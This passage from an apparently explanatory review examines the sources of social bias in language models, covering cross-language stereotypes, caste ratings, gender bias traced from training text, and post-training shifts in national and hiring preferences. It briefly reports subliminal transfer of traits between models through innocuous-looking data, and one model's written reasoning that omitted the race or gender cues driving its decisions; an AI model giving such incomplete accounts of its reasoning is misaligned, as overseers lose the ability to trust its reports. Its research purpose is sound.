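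Missed associations cannot explain everything, though, because random misses would not produce the patterns in the results. The researchers had listed each language's majority and minority groups beforehand. Where the differences were significant, prompts in a language mostly produced fewer harmful associations about its majority groups and more about its minorities. The harmful associations in French, Italian and Dutch also overlapped heavily, as did those in Spanish and Portuguese to a lesser extent.

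### A language can select a setting

Le Jeune and colleagues describe the models as "cultural chameleons" and think it plausible that they inherited each language's biases from text in that language. They did not examine the training text, however, and the biases could also have come from text in other languages. A Hindi prompt strongly suggests a story set in India, and native citizens in the Hindi stories were disproportionately South Asian. Once a model has set a story in an Indian village, it can draw on anything it has learned about Indian villages, including from English newspapers and development reports.

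Christians were one exception to the usual pattern for majorities, with more harmful associations in languages whose speakers are mostly Christian. The researchers suggest that in English stories, the label "Christian" often produced a character who was a working-class immigrant from Latin America, along with stereotypes about that group.

A prompt's language may also suggest who is speaking. When Lu and colleagues asked GPT in English to answer as a Chinese person, its answers moved towards those it gave in Chinese. The language of a prompt can also change which country a model favours.

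People's implicit attitudes also vary with the language they are tested in. Ogunnaike (2010) gave bilingual participants the same implicit test in two languages. Those tested in Arabic and French showed more pro-Moroccan attitudes in Arabic, and those tested in Spanish and English showed more pro-Spanish attitudes in Spanish. The average effect was large (d above 0.7). Presumably the participants hadn't acquired new attitudes between the two tests, so the language must have changed which associations came to mind.

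Comparing prompts in two languages therefore shows that a model has learned several cultural patterns and can switch between them, but not that it learned each pattern from text in the matching language. Researchers could next request stories set in India in both Hindi and English. If the stereotypes were the same, the setting would explain them. Any that appeared only in the Hindi stories would be more likely to have been inherited from Hindi text.

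### Caste

The 19 categories in *StereoTales* do not include caste, so the study could not have found a caste stereotype. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested for one in *Sima Alunty*. They varied the income and caste in real profiles from Shaadi.com, an Indian matchmaking site. The castes ran from Brahmin, at the top of the traditional hierarchy, through Kshatriya, Vaishya and Shudra to Dalit, the group once called "untouchable". Each prompt stated the caste of a bride or groom, and models from five families, including GPT, Gemini and the Indian BharatGPT, rated the candidates from that person's point of view.

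The models rated matches within a caste highest, by up to about 30% on a ten-point scale, and ratings fell as the distance between the castes grew. At equal distance, the models generally rated the higher-caste candidate higher, with an additional penalty for Dalits.

Models' general favouritism towards "us" could explain the preference for one's own caste, but not the ranking of five castes in the traditional order. That ranking requires specific knowledge of South Asian society, and human writing is by far the most likely source of it. The audit is therefore good evidence that models absorb a culturally specific hierarchy.

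The ratings are weaker evidence that the models favour the caste hierarchy. The models had to rate social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility from the perspective of someone of a given caste. According to a 2012 survey that Naik and colleagues cite, only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, and some couples who marry across the hierarchy face violence. A low score for social acceptance may therefore accurately predict how others would treat the couple. But a matchmaking service that ranked candidates by such scores would still discriminate against Dalits.

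### Associations that appear everywhere

Some associations hardly vary with language or period. Charlesworth (2021) found gender stereotypes in every body of text tested, across different periods, formats and age groups. On the *StereoTales* web page, Le Jeune and colleagues list 265 harmful associations from a comparison of ten languages, and more than 50 of them occur in all ten. In every language, characters who do administrative work are disproportionately women, and those who work in business, finance and law are disproportionately men. Non-binary characters work in the arts about three times as often as characters in general. Jewish characters are associated with work in business, finance or law in nine of the languages.

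A bias may be stable across languages for several reasons. Societies resemble one another in some respects, such as who does most of the office support work. Ideas also spread between societies, as the stereotype about Jews and money spread through Europe centuries ago. In these cases each language's text contains the association, so the inheritance explanation holds, but "culture" must mean something much wider than one country or language.

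In a chatbot, an association could also spread from one language to another. If most of the training text is English, a link learned from English could appear in Ukrainian stories even if Ukrainian writers seldom make it. Post-training could have a similar effect if developers apply the same preferences in every language. Neither can happen in an embedding trained only on Ukrainian text, though that text may include translations from English. A stereotype that appears in embeddings trained separately on each language is therefore much better evidence of a pattern shared by many cultures than one that appears in ten languages in a single multilingual model.

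## Following bias from the training text to the output

If a stereotype appears in both English books and a chatbot's English stories, the chatbot may have learned it from the books. Most companies keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the pretraining text of its OLMo models. Researchers can therefore compare what a model writes with the text it was trained on. They can also change that text and retrain the model.

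### Occupations in the workforce, the text and the output

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examines how 220 occupations divide between women and men in US labour statistics, the Dolma corpus of about three trillion tokens, and the output of OLMo 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma.

For the corpus, the researchers took 100,000 documents per occupation and counted gendered words, such as "she" and "uncle", in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. For the base model, they wrote 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", of which 13 were neutral, five flattering and five unflattering. The model continued each opening 50 times under each of four settings for choosing words, producing 4,600 texts per occupation. The researchers kept only texts whose gendered words were all female or all male.

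In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women were also rarer in the text than in the workforce, so the imbalance does not come entirely from accurate reporting of who does which job in America today.

The model followed its text closely. Occupations with few women in Dolma generally had few in the output, and this strong correlation held for every kind of opening and every setting. But a correlation ignores any shift that affects all occupations equally. To detect one, Thaler and colleagues subtracted women's share in the corpus from their share in the output and averaged the result over all occupations:

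amplification = mean of (share in output − share in corpus)

The result was −8.52 percentage points. Women were scarce in the text and scarcer still in the output. "Amplification" might suggest that the model exaggerated every stereotype, adding women to jobs typical of women and removing them from jobs typical of men. Instead, women's share fell in every sector except cleaning, a group that includes homemakers:

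| Sector | Change in women's share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.70 |
| Installation and repair | −14.10 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.59 |
| Construction | −7.29 |
| Education | −4.58 |
| Administrative support | −3.04 |
| Cleaning | +2.69 |

The training objective does not explain the drop in women's share, because the loss is lowest when a model matches its training text. Always picking the most likely word does not explain it either. One of the four settings used the model's probabilities unchanged, and the settings and openings together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share.

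Some of the drop may come from the way it was measured. The researchers counted individual words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, and they discarded texts with both genders. Suppose every text mentions two people, each with a 30% chance of being a woman. Both are women in 9% of texts and both are men in 49%, so once the mixed texts are discarded, women's share is 9/58, or about 16%, even though 30% of the people the model wrote about were women. This distortion disappears if each text is about one person, as many of these probably were. Reporting bias could also contribute, since phrases such as "female surgeon" add to women's share in the corpus, but the openings used the bare noun. The 8.5-point figure is therefore good evidence that the base model did not correct the imbalance in its training text, and weaker evidence that it made the imbalance worse.

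Later training reversed the shift. Women's share was 10.53 points above Dolma's after the model learned from example answers, and 27.12 points above after preference training. The example answers contained more male than female words (61% to 39%) but were more balanced than Dolma. The later models were also given questions instead of unfinished sentences, which may account for part of the change. The final model raised women's share by 52 points in the life and social sciences, but by only 7 in installation and repair.

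### When the associations form

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) saved copies of a small model throughout its training to see how it acquired such associations. The model was an LSTM, a kind of network common before the transformer, and it went through 90 million words of Wikipedia 40 times.

The model first had to learn gender itself. Early in training, information about gender was scattered across each word's vector. Nearly a third of the way through the first pass over the training text, one number in the vector came to hold most of it. After about four passes, that number alone could separate words like "she" and "daughter" from words like "he" and "son" with about 90% accuracy. It mainly marked words as female, while information about maleness stayed spread over the rest of the vector, so male was in effect the default, much as it is for writers who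 add "female" to "surgeon".

Occupations moved apart along this gender direction soon afterwards, mostly during the first half of the first pass through the text. The model began to treat "nurse" as female earlier than "receptionist", probably because "nurse" occurred 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times. At first, how common a word was best predicted the occupation's gender lean. That link then faded, and the lean came to correlate at about 0.4 with the proportions of women and men in each occupation, which the model could only have learned indirectly through text.

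Van der Wal and colleagues tried to find out which feature of the text caused the model's gender bias. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) between occupations and gendered words accounted for only part of the pattern. They conclude that the model also used other clues, which is plausible given the indirect links that word embeddings pick up. So even with complete access to the text, they could not say exactly where the gender bias for a given occupation came from.

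### Removing articles and swapping pronouns

Changing the text and training again can establish a cause without identifying every clue. Doing this separately for each article in a newspaper archive would take far too long, so Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, found a way to predict the result. They define an article's contribution to a bias as

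ΔB = B(w) − B(w̃)

Here B is the score on the Word Embedding Association Test, w is the embedding trained on all the text, and w̃ is the embedding trained without that article. If the score is 1.20 with the article and 1.19 without it, the article contributes 0.01.

The method works because GloVe, the embedding program Brunet and colleagues used, learns from a table of co-occurrence counts, so deleting an article amounts to subtracting its counts. They held most of the trained embedding fixed and calculated how far the few words in the test would move. They tried this on Simple English Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and their predictions closely matched the results of removing articles and retraining. The method can therefore identify the articles whose removal would reduce a bias most.

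This shows that the text causes the score, but not that a handful of prejudiced articles account for nearly all the bias. The score depends on many articles, some of which can raise it while others lower it, and the method selects those with the largest effect in one direction.

Language models cost much more to train, so researchers often repeat only part of the process. Biderman and colleagues did this with *Pythia* (2023), a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the pronouns changed from masculine to feminine, which reduced gender bias. Like Hu and colleagues' experiment with partisan tweets, this shows that text can change a bias late in training, but it doesn't show where the bias first came from.

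In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) intervened near the beginning of training instead, using the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. They asked the models which person the pronoun referred to in sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They selected professions for which a model answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and incorrectly when it did not. In the next stretch of training text, they found every document that mentioned those professions and changed its pronouns to the unexpected gender.

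The changes affected only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens in that stretch, but the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences shrank for both models, and for professions associated with men and with women. The one-billion-parameter model was more biased initially and improved more. Selecting the most biased cases would make some improvement likely by chance, so the researchers also repeated the training on the original text for comparison. Their swaps were crude because they changed every pronoun in a document, whether or not it referred to the person with that profession. The experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last, because the researchers continued the training for only 500 steps in the smaller model and 150 in the larger one.

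### Training from scratch on altered text

Measuring what the original text contributed from the start requires a model that never learned from it. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, made this practical by using very small models trained on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, speech to children, Wikipedia and similar sources. Training one takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an influential model from 2018. Like BERT, these models learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

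The researchers measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence or phrase to a similar one that contradicted the stereotype. They changed only the training text, and two of the changes had a control, in which they altered the same number of sentences at random:

| Change to the training text | Effect on measured bias |
|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word | Clear reduction |
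| Control: add the same number of duplicate sentences | Small reduction |
| Delete toxic and hateful sentences | Substantial reduction |
| Control: delete the same number of other sentences | Much less effect |
| Have Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences politely | Small reduction |
| Randomly change the gender or race of people mentioned | Larger reduction than adding swapped copies |

Any change to the amount of text can affect a model, but the controls show that the content of the sentences made the difference here. Adding gender-swapped copies produced similar results in four runs with different random starting points. Together with the pronoun experiments, these results are the best evidence for the second step of the inheritance explanation, that learning to predict text puts its patterns into the model.

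Toxic and hateful sentences made up only 3.39% of the text, yet deleting them noticeably reduced bias. This complicates the idea that prejudiced writing hardly matters because ordinary sentences carry the same associations. The tests may exaggerate the reduction, since some of their sentences are openly insulting, like the deleted text. But some bias remained after the deletion, and a model trained on the gender-balanced text also became less biased, even with all the toxic sentences left in.

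Rewriting had a weak effect, and Trhlik and colleagues suspect this is because the rewritten sentences brought in biases from Llama. A simpler explanation is that they had told Llama to keep the meaning. A polite sentence can still connect a group with crime or stupidity, and a model that learns from word use will learn that connection from it.

Filtering by tone leaves associations behind for the same reason. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, sampled web text and used a classifier to remove negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about any group were negative. The word "terrorist" still appeared in sentences about Arab people at 46% of its previous rate, presumably in sentences that the classifier labeled neutral. The rate of "supremacist" in sentences about white people fell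 further, to 19% of its previous level. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered text, so the effect on output is unknown.

These small models are useful for testing causes, but the size of the effects may not carry over to a model trained on trillions of tokens. A larger model can learn an association in many more indirect ways, so it could recover one that a small model loses.

### What a search of the text can miss

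Finding the sentences that state an association will not reveal all of its sources if it has many. Nadkarni and colleagues tested this with facts, which are easier to trace than stereotypes. They took facts that OLMo 2 had just learned, such as the capital of a country, and went back to the stretch of training before the model first got them right. When they replaced every document that mentioned both the country and the capital, the model got fewer of these facts right, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a simple guessing strategy. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name. These documents made up between 17% and 44% of the text.

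Earlier text may have contained the same facts, or the model could have combined clues from several documents. Either way, a researcher who looked only for direct statements would have underestimated how much the text contributed. A researcher could easily make the same mistake with a stereotype. Finding few sentences that link women with low salaries, for example, does not rule out the text as the source of a salary gap in the model's output.

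Models can also pick up preferences from text written by other models. In experiments published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted one model to show an obsession with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the training data never mentioned them. This effect, called subliminal learning, appeared in GPT-4.1 models and a small version of Qwen, and another team later found it in Gemma. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that makes further training less demanding by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones.

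If that is right, the effect may not occur in ordinary pretraining. But developers often train models on the output of other models, and subliminal learning shows that a trait can pass from one model to another even when the text contains no association that a person or a search program would detect. The inheritance explanation would not cover such a trait, because the trait would come from the training data but not from associations in human-written text.

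### From association to decision

The third step of the explanation, that the learned pattern drives behaviour, is harder to establish. Van der Wal and colleagues tested it in the small LSTM by removing gender information from the word vectors. To measure the effect, they checked whether the model represented a sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Before the removal, the gender lean of an occupation's vector correlated at 0.6 with its lean in these comparisons. The removal reduced the lean in the comparisons, and its first three rounds barely affected the model's ability to predict text.

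So the stored association at least partly caused the later bias. The method was imperfect, because the first round made the vectors of male-leaning occupations lean further towards men. Judging which sentences are similar is also much closer to measuring an association than to choosing whom to hire.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with eight or nine billion parameters in four languages. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the passage states that the grandson is struggling with the app. When asked in Dutch who was uncomfortable with the phone, Llama chose the grandfather, but it answered correctly in English, Spanish and Turkish.

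The researchers attached either the correct or the stereotyped answer to such passages and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using the model's internal vectors. The classifier worked best in the middle layers. They then estimated how strongly each layer affected the model's choice and found that the final layer affected it most. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart.

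The results do not establish that models store stereotypes in their middle layers and act on them in the final ones. Anything that affects the answer has to pass through the final layer, so a peak there is almost inevitable. The classifier may also have detected that the stereotyped answer contradicted the passage, which requires no knowledge of stereotypes. The most informative test was switching off individual features, which are small patterns of internal activity that the researchers had linked to stereotyped answers. This sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it. No feature had a consistent effect across social categories such as age and disability, so these models do not seem to have a single component that produces bias in general.

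*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) directly compared models' associations and decisions, and found almost no connection between the two. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which belong mostly to wealthy families in Santiago. Eight models divided 100 points among universities or schools of different status according to how likely someone with a given surname was to have attended each. The same models then scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, and nothing else changed.

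| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Extra decision score for elite surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 |

Most of the models clearly associated elite surnames with high status. Rarity did not explain this, because equally unusual surnames without the same history scored lower. Yet the surnames made almost no difference to the models' decisions. For five of the models, the results ruled out an effect as large as a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a statistically detectable advantage for elite names, and it was tiny.

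Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated with the effect on decisions at only 0.201, which is indistinguishable from zero. That correlation adds little, because eight models are very few and there was hardly any effect to predict. The near absence of an effect is more important, because the association alone would have suggested serious class discrimination by Gemini, but its decisions showed none.

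Associations can still be harmful. Born and colleagues found that changing a first name and pronouns shifted salary advice by thousands of dollars, and in the tests by Bai and colleagues, decisions also leaned towards the stereotype. One difference is that the models scoring the Chilean candidates were given four relevant qualifications and usually a formula for weighing them, whereas nothing in a request for salary advice determines the right number. An association that works as a default would matter much more for salary advice. But Abdullah X also removed the formula in some trials and still found no reliable advantage for elite names, so the formula alone cannot explain the difference. Gender may affect these models more than Chilean surnames do, or developers may have trained them to ignore names when scoring candidates but not when giving advice.

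## What post-training adds, removes or reverses

The most direct way to find out what post-training does to a bias is to give the same test to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so if only the assistant shows the bias, post-training must have played some part. But the comparison can mislead, because base models often fail to follow instructions, and one that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random will look unbiased whatever associations it has learned.

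### Taking the side of the developer's country

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven pairs of open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The models had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should give opposite answers to the two questions, so the main analysis used only the 31 accounts for which models usually did.

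The full test covered 28 pairs of countries. Bladon and Bent measured preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. With English prompts, the Chinese models scored:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
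| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models moved towards the side of their developer's country or region, including all three Western models, which became less favourable to China. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur one time in eight. A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts was significant (p = 0.032), but Qwen alone contributed more than a third of the total shift.

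Models also do not always favor their developer's side. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models choose between two countries' accounts of historical events. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time and over the Chinese one 71% of the time.

The result for Qwen is the most convincing because its base model almost always answered "A" or "B" as required. Mistral's base model hardly ever did, so its apparent neutrality is weak evidence that it had no preference. The post-trained Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and rated the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, though its training text can't have contained information about either country. But the preference depended heavily on the format. When Qwen first explained its reasoning in a sentence or two, the log-odds fell to 0.84, and its final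 answers favoured China only about half the time.

Bladon and Bent say they cannot distinguish a preference that post-training created from one that it only made visible. They also cannot tell whether any company intended the result, because training a model to be helpful or harmless could change its view of countries as a side effect.

### More women in nearly every occupation

OLMo 3's developers released a copy of the model after every stage of post-training, so researchers can follow a bias from one stage to the next. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) gave four of these copies a worker's occupation and education and had them write a story about that person. A separate program then inferred the character's gender in each of the 9,600 stories, which covered 15 occupations.

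| Stage completed | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | Women's share if the base model's were 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | 2.31 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 73% |
| Rewards for tasks that software can check | 3.14 | 76% |

The first step may exaggerate the effect of training. The base model continued a first-person description, while the later versions were told to write a story, and this difference alone could change who appears in the text. The last three versions had the same prompt, but the uncertainty ranges for their odds overlap widely, so the further rise is less certain.

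After post-training, women appeared more often in the stories, but the stereotypes about which jobs they do remained. Across all versions, compared with artists, the odds of a character being female were 8.21 times as high for secretaries and 0.006 times as high for carpenters.

Gadhia and colleagues also searched the roughly 2.1 million example conversations used in the first stage. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, or only about 52% of the total, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. A model that copied the gender of workers in these examples should have written about more men than women, so the simplest version of the inheritance explanation fails here. The examples may still have contributed indirectly, for instance by teaching the model a warm, encouraging style that its pretraining text associated with stories about women.

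For nearly all of 84 occupations, the base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would suggest. The older OLMo 7B underrepresented women, who appeared even less often in its output than in Dolma, its pretraining text. Both models came from the same laboratory, so learning from human writing does not always produce this bias in the same direction.

One possible reason is that the pretraining text has changed. The web now contains much more writing by chatbots, and developers sometimes add examples of instructions and answers to the last part of pretraining. Bladon and Bent suspect that something like this explains why GLM 4's base model behaved so differently from the other six. If OLMo 3's base model learned from the output of assistants that favour female characters, it inherited its lean from text, but people didn't write all of that text.

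The tests also differed. The older study counted gendered words in continuations of short openings, whereas the newer one described a person with a certain education and used a program to identify gender. The program was right for 90.5% of stories in which the researchers had specified the gender, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gender lean across nearly all occupations. Running both base models on the same prompts would show how much of the reversal comes from the models rather than the tests.

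When the prompt stated the character's gender, post-training made stories about men clearly more varied at every stage. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after the first stage, and not significantly more varied after the later two. A model can thus include more women while writing about them more uniformly than it otherwise would.

### Associations with dialect

Post-training can teach a model to speak well of a group without changing how it responds to that group's dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed models text in African American English or standard American English and had them predict what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race. They adapted the method from an experiment in which listeners judge recordings of speakers of two dialects.

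Each trait gets a score for how strongly a model associates it with African American English:

q(trait) = average of ln [ P(trait | African American English text) / P(trait | standard text) ]

Hofmann and colleagues tested models for dialect bias by comparing a word's probability after a tweet in African American English with its probability after the same tweet in standard English. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.003 after the first and 0.001 after the second, that pair adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the measured association. They found that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes, even though the models described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. The gap between how models treated these speakers and how they described African Americans was largest in models trained on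 human feedback.

Those models differed in more than their post-training, so Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves in *Aligning to What?* They applied three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B and one of the three to a Mistral model, mostly using examples Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. The models' associations with explicit names for racial groups shifted noticeably, but their associations with dialect kept the same overall pattern. Translating the training examples into African American English did not change that pattern much.

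Llama linked African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. It linked African American English with less prestigious jobs most clearly when the two sets of tweets differed in content as well as dialect, so their topics may explain part of that result. Still, Barnhart and colleagues provide good evidence that a typical round of preference training can leave earlier associations nearly unchanged.

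### Unbiased answers, biased word pairs

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, published version) reports that eight post-trained models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in word-pairing tasks and on 19 in decision tasks. The models refused about 20% of the decision tasks and none of the word-pairing tasks, which suggests they had learned to avoid decision tasks when the subject looked sensitive. But the researchers did not test any base models, so their results cannot show whether post-training weakened the associations, strengthened them or left them unchanged.

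Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made that comparison with Llama 3 70B. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that "black" was related to something negative, such as a revolver. Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" or "white" with each item. The table gives the percentage of responses that linked "black" with the negative item:

| Test | Base model | Post-trained model |
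|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training reduced the explicit bias and apparently increased the implicit one. The researchers attribute the increase to the post-trained model treating "black" as a colour in the word task, so that it doesn't recognise race or apply what it has learned about avoiding prejudice. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the post-trained model chose the stereotyped pairing 38.5% of the time, less often than chance.

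To test this explanation, they replaced the internal vectors for "black" and "white" in the smaller Llama 3 8B with vectors taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", and the bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Making the model treat the words as racial terms therefore reduced the bias, whereas it would be expected to increase the bias if noticing race were the problem.

This result supports the explanation but weakens the claim that post-training made the model more prejudiced. If the model takes "black" to mean a colour, it may pair it with "revolver" because many guns are black. The base model's scores were also fairly close to the 50% expected from random answers, so part of the increase may come from the model getting better at the task.

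The effect of reasoning is consistent with this account. It weakened the link between race and guilt but not the one involving skin tone, and Apsel and Jones found hardly any effect for weight either, where words such as "thin" have many uses unrelated to people. Reasoning may give a model another chance to recognise a stereotype and apply what it learned in post-training. But Llama 3.3's average score hardly changed, so even if it recognised the stereotype, that wasn't enough. OpenAI's average fell by about two thirds, but that comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

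### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Comparing a model before and after post-training cannot show whether the new data introduced a bias or brought out one that was already there. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) addressed this by training two models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, each on its own set of example answers and on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random starting points.

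They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. One example is preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, though the two are the same. Treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space, they calculated the average distance between models:

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
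| Example answers | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same example answers. Models within each group still differed considerably, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

The individual scores show how studies of post-training can reach opposite conclusions. One test measured whether a believable conclusion makes a model more willing to accept a valid argument. Both base models scored close to zero, but after training on their original examples, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. After the two sets of examples were swapped, most versions of each model still leaned in that model's original direction. The examples brought out the effect, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. A study that only compared scores before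 and after training would attribute the effect to the examples.

Something similar could be true of Qwen's preference for China. Training the Qwen and Llama base models on each other's post-training data would help determine whether it is, but their developers have not released that data.

T5 and OLMo also differ in design and size, so "pretraining" in this experiment covers more than text. Itzhak and colleagues swapped only example answers, not human preferences, and few of the 32 biases concern social groups. The experiment therefore shows that earlier training can determine how a model responds to later training, but does not establish this for gender or race.

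### Hiring decisions that reverse the usual bias

Some post-trained models favour the groups that human employers have often discriminated against. In an American field experiment, employers responded more often to applications with white-sounding names than to identical ones with Black-sounding names. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the names on real résumés in the same way and had language models decide whom to interview.

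With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

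Post-training is a plausible cause of the bias, because developers try to prevent discrimination against women and minorities and could overshoot. But the study included no base models, so it could not compare the bias before and after post-training. The bias might also come from pretraining text, since companies and consultants write a great deal about recruiting more people from these groups. Removing phrases about diversity from the description of Meta's culture left the bias about as strong, so those phrases did not cause it. But the prompts still warned against discrimination, and the models may have been overreacting to those warnings.

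The direction of the bias also depends on the task. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 assign a secretarial job and an executive job to a Black candidate and a white candidate, it tended to give the white candidate the executive job. Deciding whether to interview a single applicant is a different task, so a newer model may reproduce a common stereotype when it matches people to roles and still favour the stereotyped group when it selects people for interviews.

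Reasoning did not reliably remove bias. Asking three commercial models for brief reasons before their decision removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

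To find out whether the models' internal representation of race and gender caused the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited it in four open models. They found a direction u in the model's internal vectors that separated, for example, Black candidates from white ones, and moved every vector v to a neutral point along it:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The value b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black candidates average 3 along this direction and white candidates average 1, b is 2, and the edit sets every candidate's value to 2 while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was a university, such as the historically Black Morehouse College.

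The experiment supports the third step of the inheritance explanation, that the learned pattern drives behaviour, because changing the representation changed the decisions. But it doesn't show at which stage of training the model learned to favour one group.

### Do models value some lives more than others?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a more surprising reversal. The study repeatedly made models choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. This is hard to explain as ordinary favouritism towards the developer's country.

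The calculation assumes that the value of saving N people follows a curve like this:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The parameter a measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number of lives, and b measures how much they favour the group. If a is the same for two groups, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (b₂ − b₁)/a. If the values of b differ by 0.5, one life in the favoured group is worth about 1.6 lives in the other when a = 1, and about 148 when a = 0.1. A huge exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly prefers one group, or that its preferences depend little on the number of lives.

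Forced choices can also turn a slight lean into a consistent ranking, because a model that is almost indifferent still has to pick a side. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that GPT-4o valued lives equally across nationalities when it was allowed to give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested the stated preferences of 24 models and found that they chose "equal preference" or "depends" between 48.2% and 100% of the time when those options were available.

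Khan and colleagues also found that minor changes to a questionnaire, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often shifted models' responses on other values by more than the typical difference between countries. A ranking from one questionnaire format may therefore not reflect a stable preference.

Neutral answers are also imperfect evidence, because post-training may have taught models to give them whenever a question concerns equality. A model could say that all lives are equal and still favour one person over another when only one can get a job or a hospital bed. The forced-choice results are best understood as evidence of how a model breaks ties, and they do not support the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice many Americans to save one Pakistani. Qwen's answers about China call for the same caution, because they were much less one-sided when it could write an explanation before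 answering.

### Another form of inheritance?

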